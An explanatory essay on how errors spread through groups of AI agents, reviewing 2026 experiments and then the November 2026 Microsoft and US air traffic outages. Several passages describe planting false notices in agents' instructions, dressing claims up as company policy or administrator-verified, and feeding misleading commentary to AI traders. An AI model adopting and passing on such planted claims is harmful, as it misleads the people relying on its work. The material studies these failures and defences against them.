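Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, treat a false claim like an infection. An agent has adopted the claim if it repeats it or relies on it. In each round, an agent that has adopted the claim drops it with probability δ. Each adopter whose messages an agent reads passes the claim on with probability β. If sᵢ is the probability that agent i has adopted the claim, then in the next round

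sᵢ′ = (1 − δ)sᵢ + (1 − sᵢ)[1 − ∏ⱼ(1 − βsⱼ)]

where the product covers every agent j whose messages agent i reads. The expression in square brackets is the chance that at least one of them passes the claim on.

Suppose every agent reads k others. While adopters are still rare, their expected number changes by a factor of about 1 − δ + βk per round, so the claim spreads if

βk > δ

For example, suppose β is 0.1 and δ is 0.2. If each agent reads one other, the number of adopters falls by 10% a round. If each reads three others, it rises by 10% a round, even though β and δ are the same. When some agents have more connections than others, Xie and colleagues replace k with the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of which agents read which.

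They fitted the model to groups with different communication patterns:

| Pattern | Chance that a message passes the claim on (β) | Chance of dropping it in a round (δ) | Agents with the claim at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star, with one central agent | 0.67 | 0 | 100% |
| Chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| Chain with sideways links | 0.85 | 0.02 | 82% |
| Mesh, with no central agent | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

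Agents almost never dropped the claim after adopting it. In the mesh, a single message passed it on only 37% of the time, but by the model's formula, an agent that hears it from three others at once adopts it 75% of the time. In a strictly one-way chain, the eigenvalue is zero and the formula predicts no growth, yet a claim can still reach the last agent. The threshold is therefore more useful for groups whose members reply to one another.

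The team tested how far an ordinary mistake might spread by planting a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source in the first agent's instructions. They did this in six widely used programs for running groups of agents. In five, every agent ended up with the error, and making some agents reviewers did not reliably stop it.

In groups with a central agent, errors spread much further when they began with that agent. In one program, an error that began there reached the whole group, compared with 9.7% of the group when it began with an ordinary worker. In another, the figures were 100% and 15.9%. This is the pattern Albert and colleagues would expect from a network with hubs.

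Agents were more likely to accept the planted notice than most accidental errors, because developers train them to follow their instructions. In a separate test, the team put a bare false claim into ordinary messages, and it reached the final product in under 12% of runs in most settings, but 47% in one. When the team presented the claim as company policy or as verified by an administrator, it reached the final product in at least 85% of runs in five of the six programs. That test simulated an attack, but official documents also go out of date without an attacker, as the wiki page at Amazon did.

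Xie and colleagues also report that later corrections leave more contaminated work to clean up. The group produced 1 round of contaminated work when the correction came at step 2, and an average of 3.9 rounds when it came at step 6. This increase is partly true by definition, since the measure counts the contaminated work that the agents produced before the correction. It does not show that agents become harder to persuade.

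The team's remedy is a filter that splits each message into individual claims and checks them against a record of confirmed ones. It sends any claim that contradicts the record back to the agent that made it. The filter kept the error out of the final result in at least 89% of runs.

### Why some chains correct errors

Other groups of agents remove errors as they work. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten subjects, from photosynthesis to the Roman Empire. Each agent saw the question and all the earlier answers, then wrote its own. The researchers split the answers into individual claims and scored how poorly the evidence supported each one, from 0 (fully supported) to 1. In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last.

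They also followed individual claims from one agent to the next. The next agent corrected 35% of them, weakened 19%, left 21% unchanged, made 7% worse and deleted 11%. Most of the rest were sound claims that it needlessly changed or removed. These deletions and needless changes help explain why factual accuracy fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, even as unsupported claims became rarer.

The published averages imply that the same model always went first in these runs and another always went third, so part of the improvement could come from the third model being more careful. But reading the other agents' answers did help. When Jamshidi and colleagues moved the usual first model to last place, it scored about 0.33, compared with 0.42 when it went first.

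Their account of the process has the same form as Jacobson's equation for queues. If hᵢ is the error after agent i, then, leaving out random variation,

hᵢ = αhᵢ₋₁ + c

where α is the share of the previous error that survives and c is the new error that each agent adds. If α is 0.5 and c is 0.1, an initial error of 0.4 falls to 0.3, then 0.25, and settles at 0.2, where new mistakes balance corrections. More agents can't push it any lower. If α is 1 or more, the errors pile up.

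The two studies probably got different results because their agents had different chances to notice the mistake. A language model is trained on plenty of text about photosynthesis, so it can recognise a false claim about it. It cannot independently check whether a company has moved its data, especially when its instructions say so. The tasks also differed, since Jamshidi's agents rewrote an answer, which encourages correction, while many of Xie's agents built each stage of a project on the previous one. A chain is therefore more likely to correct an error if later agents can check it against something other than the message that contained it.

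### Predicting the damage from each agent's response

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, tried to predict how much an error would affect a group of agents by measuring each agent separately. They ran each task twice, once normally and once with a planted error, and scored how much each agent's input and output differed between the two runs. An agent dampens the error if its output changes less than its input, and amplifies it if its output changes more.

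They predict the effect on the final answer by multiplying the responses along each route through the group and adding the results. Suppose three agents in a line each pass on 80% of an error. The final answer then contains 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, of the original error. But if an error can reach the last agent by two routes, and each route carries 60% of it, the total is 120%. Agents that each reduce errors can therefore form a group that amplifies them. The full method uses matrices instead of single numbers, because one kind of error can turn into another.

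Yu's team tested the method on three models and six ways of organising agents, including chains, votes and debates. The average rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.84, where 1 means a perfect ranking. Direct regression, which predicts the final error from the planted one without accounting for the agents in between, scored 0.47. The method was less good at predicting the size of the effect. It was off by an average of 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, only slightly better than direct regression at 0.25 to 0.26. An engineer could use the method to decide which design to worry about most, but not to forecast how much damage an error would do.

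The method was also useful for repairs. When the researchers disabled one agent in a group, the method identified that agent 77% of the time, compared with 43% for picking out agents whose behaviour had changed. The method allows for the possibility that an agent is behaving differently just because it received bad input.

The number of agents that saw the planted error made the largest difference in the study. When a single agent received it, the groups' accuracy fell by an average of about 2 to 4 percentage points, depending on the model. When every agent that read the shared input received the same error, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 points. A group can outvote or correct one misled member, but not when the same source has misled them all.

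### Why more agents don't cancel a shared error

Averaging many judgements usually removes most of the error if the judgements are independent, but it doesn't remove an error they all share. For example, the average of a hundred clocks that are each a little fast or slow will be close to the right time. If their owners set them all by the same wrong signal, the average will be off by the same amount as the signal.

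Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, apply the standard formula for this effect to AI agents. Suppose N agents make errors that each have variance σ², a measure of how widely they scatter, and the correlation between any two agents' errors is ρ. The variance of the average error is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by N². There are N variances of σ² and N(N − 1) covariances of ρσ², so

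variance of the average = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] ÷ N² = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Adding agents shrinks (1 − ρ)σ²/N towards zero, because the agents' separate errors cancel. The remaining term, ρσ², comes from the error the agents share. It doesn't contain N, so adding more agents can't reduce it.

Ross and colleagues estimated σ² at 0.021 and ρσ² at 0.010 for a set of language models, which implies a correlation of about 0.5. With those values, the formula gives:

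| Models averaged | Variance if errors were independent | Variance with the measured correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 10 | 0.0021 | 0.0111 |
| 1,000 | 0.00002 | 0.0100 |

The estimates come from a trading test. Seven models each responded to 64 scenarios that varied the gap between an asset's price and its true value, the recent trend, the volatility and the analysts' views. The researchers removed the part of each model's trading that responded to the gap, since that part corrects the price. They then compared what was left between the two models in each of the 21 possible pairs.

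Pairs of more capable models behaved more alike. Together, the models' capability and whether they came from the same company explained 47% or 58% of the variation in correlation, depending on the capability test. Coming from the same company made no significant difference by itself. A customer who buys models from several leading companies may therefore get less variety than expected.

Each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so this is weaker evidence than 21 independent pairs would be. After the researchers removed the response to the gap, the remainder included reactions to trends and analysts' views as well as error. Two good traders might sensibly react to these trends and views in the same way.

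The title's claim does not follow from a higher correlation (ρ) alone, because the shared error also depends on σ², and better models may make smaller errors. If ρ rises from 0.4 to 0.6 while σ² falls from 0.02 to 0.01, the shared part falls from 0.008 to 0.006. Ross and colleagues acknowledge this condition, but the regression on capability covers only the correlation.

### AI traders with good and bad information

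The team next simulated markets in one asset, whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later dropped to 90. Some traders in each market were AI agents, all copies of a single model, and the rest bought and sold at random.

When the information was sound, the price moved steadily closer to the true value as AI agents replaced random traders, with all three models tested. The agents acted alike, but they were right, so correlated behavior is not harmful in itself. For example, engineers want every server to apply a correct security update.

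The result reversed when every agent read the same misleading commentary. In each round, eight comments claimed that the stated value was 25–30% too high and told the agents to trade on a lower figure. In markets made up entirely of AI agents, the average gap between price and true value grew to five to seven times that of a market of random traders. One model traded in the right direction only 42% of the time, whereas all three models had always done so with neutral commentary.

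This condition resembles an attack more than an accident, and Ross and colleagues call it "adversarial". A broken data feed might give every agent the same wrong number, but it would not also give them eight arguments for believing that number. The experiment is good evidence that a shared source can turn helpful agents into harmful ones, but weak evidence of how often this would happen without an attacker.

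### Sixteen agents and two servers

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) describes an experiment that more closely resembles an internet service and involves no misinformation. Sixteen agents each had one job to finish on either of two simulated servers. Server A could handle six jobs a round, and server B could handle two.

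The agents first worked without any failure. When they could see how many requests each server had received in the previous round, all 16 went to server A, which accepted six. The ten rejected agents then moved to server B, which had been idle. B accepted two, and the other eight went back to A. All 12 groups tested followed the same sequence. The agents needed four rounds for work that the servers could have done in two, and they finished sooner when the researchers hid the request counts.

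In another test, server A had just recovered from a failure, but an out-of-date status report still listed it as down. Nine jobs remained, and the two servers could complete eight in the one round left. The researchers showed every agent a correct record of a successful request to A. With four of the five models tested, the agents then sent nearly every job to A and completed about six. With the fifth, they favoured B, the smaller server, and completed fewer than five. If each agent had chosen at random, with a 74% chance of picking A, the group would have completed 7.4 jobs on average.

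A small change helped two of the models. The researchers gave each agent a random number without saying what it was for:

| Model | No number | Same number for the whole group | Different number for each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 jobs | 5.12 jobs | 7.25 jobs |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 jobs | 5.50 jobs | 7.25 jobs |

Each model chose A about equally often whether the numbers were shared or different. But sharing the numbers affected whether the members of a group all chose the same server at once, which ρ measures. Bush and Meyer had recommended adding randomness for this reason in 2002. It did not work for every model, because Claude Haiku 5.5 always chose A whatever number it received.

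Ezaki and colleagues also found that crowding did no harm when six jobs were waiting instead of nine, or when the agents had one more round to finish them. In those cases, the agents that crowded onto A completed as many jobs as the two servers could have handled together. Spare capacity and time loosened the coupling, as they do in Perrow's theory.

Unlike real servers, the simulated ones used no resources to reject extra requests and kept working at full speed. The experiment therefore could not have produced a metastable failure, but it shows how agents might trigger one.

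### From small groups to the internet

The researchers planted most of the errors themselves, so these experiments measure what happens after an error appears. Estimating the risk to the internet would also require knowing how often agents make serious mistakes in normal work and how often ordinary safeguards catch them. For example, if one task in 10,000 produces a serious mistake and half of those mistakes spread, one task in 20,000 leads to a wider failure. The experiments estimate only the share of mistakes that spread. Most of the groups produced answers, documents or trades, and none changed the settings of a running cloud service, where staged releases and limits on requests might have contained the damage.

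The variance formula holds for any number of agents, but nobody can apply it to the internet without knowing ρ. Agents in a laboratory often receive identical instructions, while agents on the internet work for different people with different data. Those differences might spread out their choices, as the random numbers did for two of Ezaki's models. But millions of agents may run on the same few models and read the same status pages and software manuals. The formula also describes an average, but an outage depends more on whether enough agents overload a particular service by doing the same thing in the same minute.

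The danger of shared inputs has the best support because Yu's, Ross's and Ezaki's teams all found it in different tasks. There is less support for the claim that collaboration alone amplifies mistakes, since Jamshidi's chains reduced mistakes.

Laboratory experiments also differ from the internet in who controls the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish groups of agents that one organisation runs, groups that several organisations run under agreed rules, and agents in open environments where nobody is in charge. Most of the remedies in these experiments suit a single organisation, which can filter every message or give every agent a different number. On the open internet, a service can only limit the requests that reach it. In 2025, Hammond and colleagues called for studies of how well simulations match real deployments, but none of these experiments includes that comparison.

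## November 2026: the Microsoft and air traffic failures and the dispute over AI's part

On 12 November 2026, Microsoft's email service failed around the world. The next day, a fault in the network that connects American air traffic controllers stopped departures across the United States. By 17 November, JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines and the National Security Agency had also had outages, and people began to ask whether AI had caused them. Microsoft and US officials have since explained the first two failures in some detail, so readers can check the theories against those explanations.

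### How Microsoft's servers overloaded one another

Connections to Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations, pass through gateway servers. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) traces the outage to a latent defect in a Windows configuration specific to these servers. With details from IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage*, the sequence was:

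1. In July, Microsoft began to install a fix on the gateway servers. It contained a defect that appeared only under certain heavy loads, when many tasks needed the same internal resource. The tasks waited for one another and used up the server's memory and processing time.
2. At 01:07 UTC on 12 November, a routing problem in the eastern United States made Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, time out. Its traffic automatically failed over to the gateway that Exchange Online was using.
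3. Nearly 14% of that gateway's capacity was out of service while Microsoft installed a new version of its software.
4. About 15 hours after the failover, North American traffic reached its daily peak. Some servers hit the defect and stopped responding.
5. Traffic-management software sent their connections to the servers that still worked. Those servers had the same defect, and the extra load made them fail too.
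6. When North America ran out of capacity, the traffic moved to other regions and spread the disruption worldwide.

In less than two hours, servers across the fleet had hit the defect. At the worst point, more than 80% of the North American servers were unresponsive.

An example with invented numbers shows why no single condition was enough to cause the failure. Suppose 100 servers each carry 1 unit of traffic at the daily peak. Their designers believe each can carry 1.6, but the defect freezes a server at 1.3. With 14 servers out, the other 86 carry 1.16 units each, which is safe. If Teams adds 15 units while all 100 servers are running, each carries 1.15, which is also safe. If both happen at once, 86 servers share 115 units and each has to carry 1.34. When the first server freezes, the load on each of the others rises to 1.35, and by the time only 20 are left, each would need to carry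 5.75. In Motter and Lai's terms, the undetected defect had halved the spare capacity, from 60% to 30%.

Microsoft's load tests missed the defect partly because they used weaker machines. Charles Lamanna, a senior Microsoft executive, said in a statement in ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) that the problem was worse on newer hardware with more processor cores. More cores let a server run more tasks at once, so more tasks competed for the same resource.

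Every gateway server had the defect, so an engineer who knew about it and the load that triggered it would probably have predicted a cascade. The worldwide spread was harder to foresee. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* reports that the gateway had partitions meant to contain such a failure, but a separate fault stopped them from working. The outage therefore fits Cook's description of several faults that do serious harm only in combination.

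Microsoft's explanation changed over eight days. The company first blamed an earlier network capacity upgrade, according to IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026). On 16 November, Lamanna said the missing 14% of capacity was due to an unrelated issue from the previous day, but the final report attributes it to planned maintenance.

### Why the recovery took almost a day

The disruption lasted from 16:20 UTC on 12 November to 16:10 the next day. According to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026), engineers took three hours, until 19:20, to establish that the problem was too many unavailable servers rather than too much traffic.

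In an internal memo, Microsoft vice-president Amanda Silver described the response as a "fog of war". Engineers exchanged more than 11,000 messages in 11 Teams chats, and their diagnostic data was scattered across several systems. Teams chats worked for most of the outage, so the engineers could still talk to each other, whereas Facebook's engineers had lost many of their internal tools in 2021.

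Restarting the servers did not help at first, because each restarted server received a backlog of requests, hit the defect again and froze. This was a metastable failure, because the backlog kept it going after the daily peak had passed.

Microsoft's usual tools for undoing a change could not quickly reverse one that was several months old, so engineers had to write an update that restored the earlier behaviour. They removed each server from service, restarted it, installed the update, restarted it again and returned it to service. They did this in groups and readmitted users gradually. By 07:20 UTC on 13 November, they had reversed the faulty change on part of the gateway's capacity. Teknófilo's *Por qué cayó Microsoft 365* reports that European service returned to normal at 11:35 and Outlook on the web recovered worldwide at 14:17.

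Teams, SharePoint and OneDrive recovered early by moving traffic to a second gateway, built differently from the first. Exchange Online had too many connections to move them all, which shows that such a backup protects only as much traffic as it has room for. The early recoveries are good evidence for keeping backups that do not share the main system's software. AT&T in 1990 and NATS in 2023 had no such backups.

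About 430 million people use Microsoft 365. British hospitals cancelled some operations, and some staff went back to paper records. OpenAI and Anthropic reported errors in the software that connects their AI models to Microsoft email. The Anderson Economic Group, a consulting firm, estimated the losses at about $7 billion. Microsoft found no permanently lost business messages, partly because it had extended the period for retrying delivery from 24 to 48 hours.

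Microsoft has promised changes that would address the cascade directly. Windows Central's *Microsoft reveals how a hidden software defect spiraled* (2026) lists smaller failure zones, separate blocks of gateway capacity and a different response when Teams traffic fails over. Microsoft also plans to turn away excess requests and have AI agents help engineers interpret diagnostic data. Such agents might have cleared some of Silver's fog, although Microsoft 365 Copilot, the company's AI assistant for office work, was among the affected services.

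### A router in Arkansas stops American flights

US radar stations, radio sites and control centres exchange data over an ageing telecommunications network that L3Harris, a defence contractor, has run for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) since 2002. On Friday 13 November, an L3Harris technician was replacing equipment at a remote radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, as part of a change from copper lines to fibre.

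MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop* summarises the preliminary account that FAA head Bryan Bedford gave Congress on 1 December. A technician had tried and failed to install a router at the site on 21 October. When he returned on 13 November, a fault in the main fibre line, which he did not know about, interfered with the router's configuration. He went ahead anyway, and the router then sent so much traffic over a backup line that it overwhelmed parts of the network.

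The network received about 200 to 250 connection attempts a second. A large internet service could easily handle this load, but the FAA's older equipment became unstable. According to IBTimes UK's *FAA Investigates Routers in Two States After Nationwide Flight Halt*, equipment at a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, also began to flood the network when the Arkansas router came on. L3Harris had replaced the Texas equipment about three weeks earlier. In mid-November, investigators still did not know why it had reacted.

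The instability reached 17 of the country's 22 regional control centres and several facilities that guide aircraft near airports. The FAA stopped departures at 3:54 p.m. Eastern time and allowed them again at 8:15 p.m. About 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the stop began, and all landed safely because some radio frequencies and radar feeds kept working. The failure and its aftermath disrupted more than 18,000 flights and 1.5 million passengers over three days, according to the Reuters story *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* in The Straits Times.

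L3Harris stabilised the network by blocking traffic from the two sites. Technicians also switched off a broadcasting function on about 60 similar routers as a precaution, according to Military Aerospace's *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide*. The engineers who revived the ARPANET in 1980 did much the same when they made every machine ignore updates from IMP 50. In both cases, messages circulated repeatedly and overwhelmed equipment that was otherwise sound. Unlike in Microsoft's outage, nobody has reported that the air traffic network stayed overloaded after L3Harris cut off the sources.

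Sean Duffy, the transportation secretary, told a Senate panel that the work took place on a busy Friday afternoon because his department thought of El Dorado as a remote site with little or no effect on national airspace, according to KSL's *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed*. The site's effect on national airspace is the kind of unforeseen connection that Perrow warned about. The department also had some reason for confidence, because L3Harris had done this kind of work "thousands of times" without such trouble, as Duffy said in MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*.

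### Who was responsible for the ground stop?

The organisations involved agree that messages flooded the network, but disagree about whose mistake it was.

| Organisation | Its explanation |
|---|---|
| FAA and Transportation Department | L3Harris installed and configured the router badly. The router itself was sound. The FAA should have supervised L3Harris more closely, and the network had a design flaw. |
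| L3Harris | Two types of router were incompatible, and the change from copper to fibre made this worse. |
| Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), whose Juniper business made the new device | The device did not fail. It worked as the installer had configured it. |
| Cisco, which made the other routers | The two types can work together if the installer integrates them properly. L3Harris was slow to detect the trouble. |

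These explanations can be reconciled, because two devices can each follow their settings and still be incompatible under those settings. RVS's commentary on Perrow raised the same difficulty, that a fault in the connection between two parts belongs to neither. L3Harris installed the equipment and ran the network, so it is the obvious candidate to have tested the devices together before connecting them to a live network, but the FAA also has a role in testing new equipment.

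Each party also has interests to protect. L3Harris has a contract to keep, HPE and Cisco sell routers, and Duffy is asking Congress for $50 billion to modernise air traffic control. They dispute even simple facts. L3Harris said it had asked the router's manufacturer for a software change, but HPE said on 1 December that it had received no such request, according to Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026). HPE's chief executive also said the device was not a router but a platform for converting older circuits to packets.

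The newest findings come from an early December Wall Street Journal investigation, carried in Hindustan Times as *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop*. Cisco concluded, in an analysis seen by the reporters, that L3Harris had prolonged the failure by detecting the instability late. The source in El Dorado was not located until hours after the trouble began, with help from an FAA employee. The investigation also describes patchy testing, flawed network design and weak government oversight.

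Much of the evidence is still unavailable. Duffy complained on 2 December that L3Harris had not handed over its network logs, while the company said that FAA officials had been reading them at its headquarters since 14 November. Bedford told reporters that the FAA had been unable to interview the technician, according to The Straits Times' *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue*. Duffy has asked his department's inspector general to investigate. Until that investigation is finished, the broad sequence of events is more reliable than any account of who was to blame.

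### An attack, or code written by AI?

Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said officials had "looked very closely" at the other outages of that week and ruled out cyberattacks (Deutscher, 2026, *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*). Officials also told NBC that an attack had not caused the outage at the National Security Agency, though they did not specify the cause. Later evidence could still change these conclusions, since regulators charged Sarao almost five years after the Flash Crash. But Microsoft's outage and the ground stop both have detailed explanations that don't involve an attack.

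Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, suggested on 16 November that AI systems able to write and change code might be contributing to the outages. Microsoft rules this out for its own outage and said in its first statement that the fault was "not related to cyber or AI". Only Microsoft can know how its engineers wrote the July fix, and it sells AI coding tools, so outside confirmation would strengthen its denial. Still, nobody has produced evidence against the denial.

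The ground stop gives Mullin's theory even less support. A person was installing a device by hand, and none of the organisations blaming one another has blamed AI.

The other outages are harder to assess. Chase attributed its delayed transactions to an internal software bug, and United cited a technology problem, but neither explanation shows whether AI played a part. Walker describes one way it could have: AI lets engineers produce code faster than reviewers can check it. This would fit the link DORA found between AI use and unstable releases. Connecting that link to any of the November outages would require evidence about a particular faulty change and about how many similar changes did no harm.

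### Patching in a hurry

Clayton described a less direct role for AI. He said the authorities believed the outages had happened because companies were patching security flaws "on much larger scale" than before. AI models have found thousands of flaws in recent months, and attackers can use the same kind of model to find and exploit them, so companies have to install more patches in less time. Prince Kohli, who runs a software-testing company, told Deutscher that companies often install them without fully understanding how a change will affect connected systems.

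Suppose one patch in 10,000 causes a serious outage. A company that installs 1,000 patches a year can then expect one such outage a decade. If it installs 5,000 a year, it can expect one every two years, or one every year if haste doubles the chance that a patch goes wrong. AI would then have raised the number of outages without writing any of the faulty code, though it might also have prevented some attacks.

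The two best-documented failures do not fit this explanation well. Microsoft released its July fix in stages over several weeks, and the fix then ran worldwide for three months, so it was not rushed. The work in Arkansas replaced a copper line that was about to go out of service. Clayton may have had information about the other outages, but the owners of those systems have not published enough for anyone to check his claim.

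Frequent updates could still have contributed to Microsoft's outage by reducing capacity, since part of the gateway was out of service for a software update. If every update takes a seventh of the servers out for a day, a company that updates monthly has reduced capacity during about one daily peak in 30, compared with one in seven for a company that updates weekly. Faster patching would then make dangerous combinations of peak demand and reduced capacity more common, even if every patch were perfect. There is no evidence that this update was a security patch, so the idea remains conjecture for the November outage.

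Pressure to patch quickly is likely to grow. Jason Henderson, another Microsoft executive, wrote after the outage that one urgent fix had taken five or six days to reach all the company's servers. He wants urgent security fixes installed safely worldwide within an hour of the problem being detected. This would leave attackers much less time, but a faulty update could also spread before anyone caught it, as CrowdStrike's did in 2024. A slow release can also miss a defect, as one did in July.

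### Old cascades and missing safeguards

Fong-Jones told Walker that the outages were a "decades-old phenomenon" of cascading failures and had nothing to do with writing or releasing code with AI. She is right about the mechanism at Microsoft, where overloaded servers failed one after another. AT&T's engineers would have recognized it in 1990. The ground stop also spread by overload, but through a flood of messages. Her explanation fits Chase less well, because that outage may have been an ordinary bug.

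However, AI could still make the triggers more common even if the mechanism is familiar, just as a new kind of heater could start more house fires without changing how they spread. Fong-Jones may well be right that AI had no part in November's outages, but the explanations of what triggered each outage are better evidence for that than the age of the mechanism.

David Woods, an emeritus professor of systems engineering at Ohio State University, blamed organisations for making complex systems faster and cheaper while removing tests, cross-checks and other safeguards. Both major failures give his view some support. Microsoft tested on the wrong hardware, and its partitions failed. Duffy said L3Harris had inadequate equipment for monitoring the network.

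These facts show that safeguards were weak, but not that organisations had been removing them, as Woods claims. Showing that would require comparing the tests and monitoring of 2026 with those of earlier years. Microsoft had also paid for a second, differently built gateway, the opposite of what Woods describes. It may instead have trusted too much in a safeguard that usually worked, redirecting traffic away from broken servers. Lamanna remarked that the gateway component had been through "roughly ten years' worth of acceptable failures". Redirecting traffic normally keeps such failures acceptable, but in November it spread the overload.

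### A record week in a quiet month

Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, thought people were seeing a pattern in a coincidence. Downdetector, a website that collects users' reports of problems, received nearly 6 million reports from Americans in the seven days to 16 November, the highest weekly total in a year. But over the previous 30 days it had recorded only three major outages, compared with a typical five.

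The two figures measure different things. The number of reports depends on how many people notice a failure and report it, so one outage at a company with hundreds of millions of users can set a record. Some week in every year will also have the most reports, whatever the trend. The number of major outages, which was below normal, is a better guide to whether failures are becoming more frequent.

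Coincidence can account for a cluster of this size. If major outages occur independently and average five every 30 days, a week has about 1.17 on average. The chance of three or more in a given week is

1 − e^(−1.17)(1 + 1.17 + 1.17²/2) ≈ 11%

So even if all three of the month's major outages fell in the same week, an ordinary year should have about six such weeks. The three outages Downdetector counted may not be the ones that made the news, but the calculation shows how easily unrelated failures can occur close together.

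The quiet month is also weak evidence that nothing has changed. If hurried patching had raised the average from five major outages a month to six, there would still be about a 15% chance of seeing three or fewer, compared with 27% at the old rate. Detecting an increase of that size would take many months of counts.
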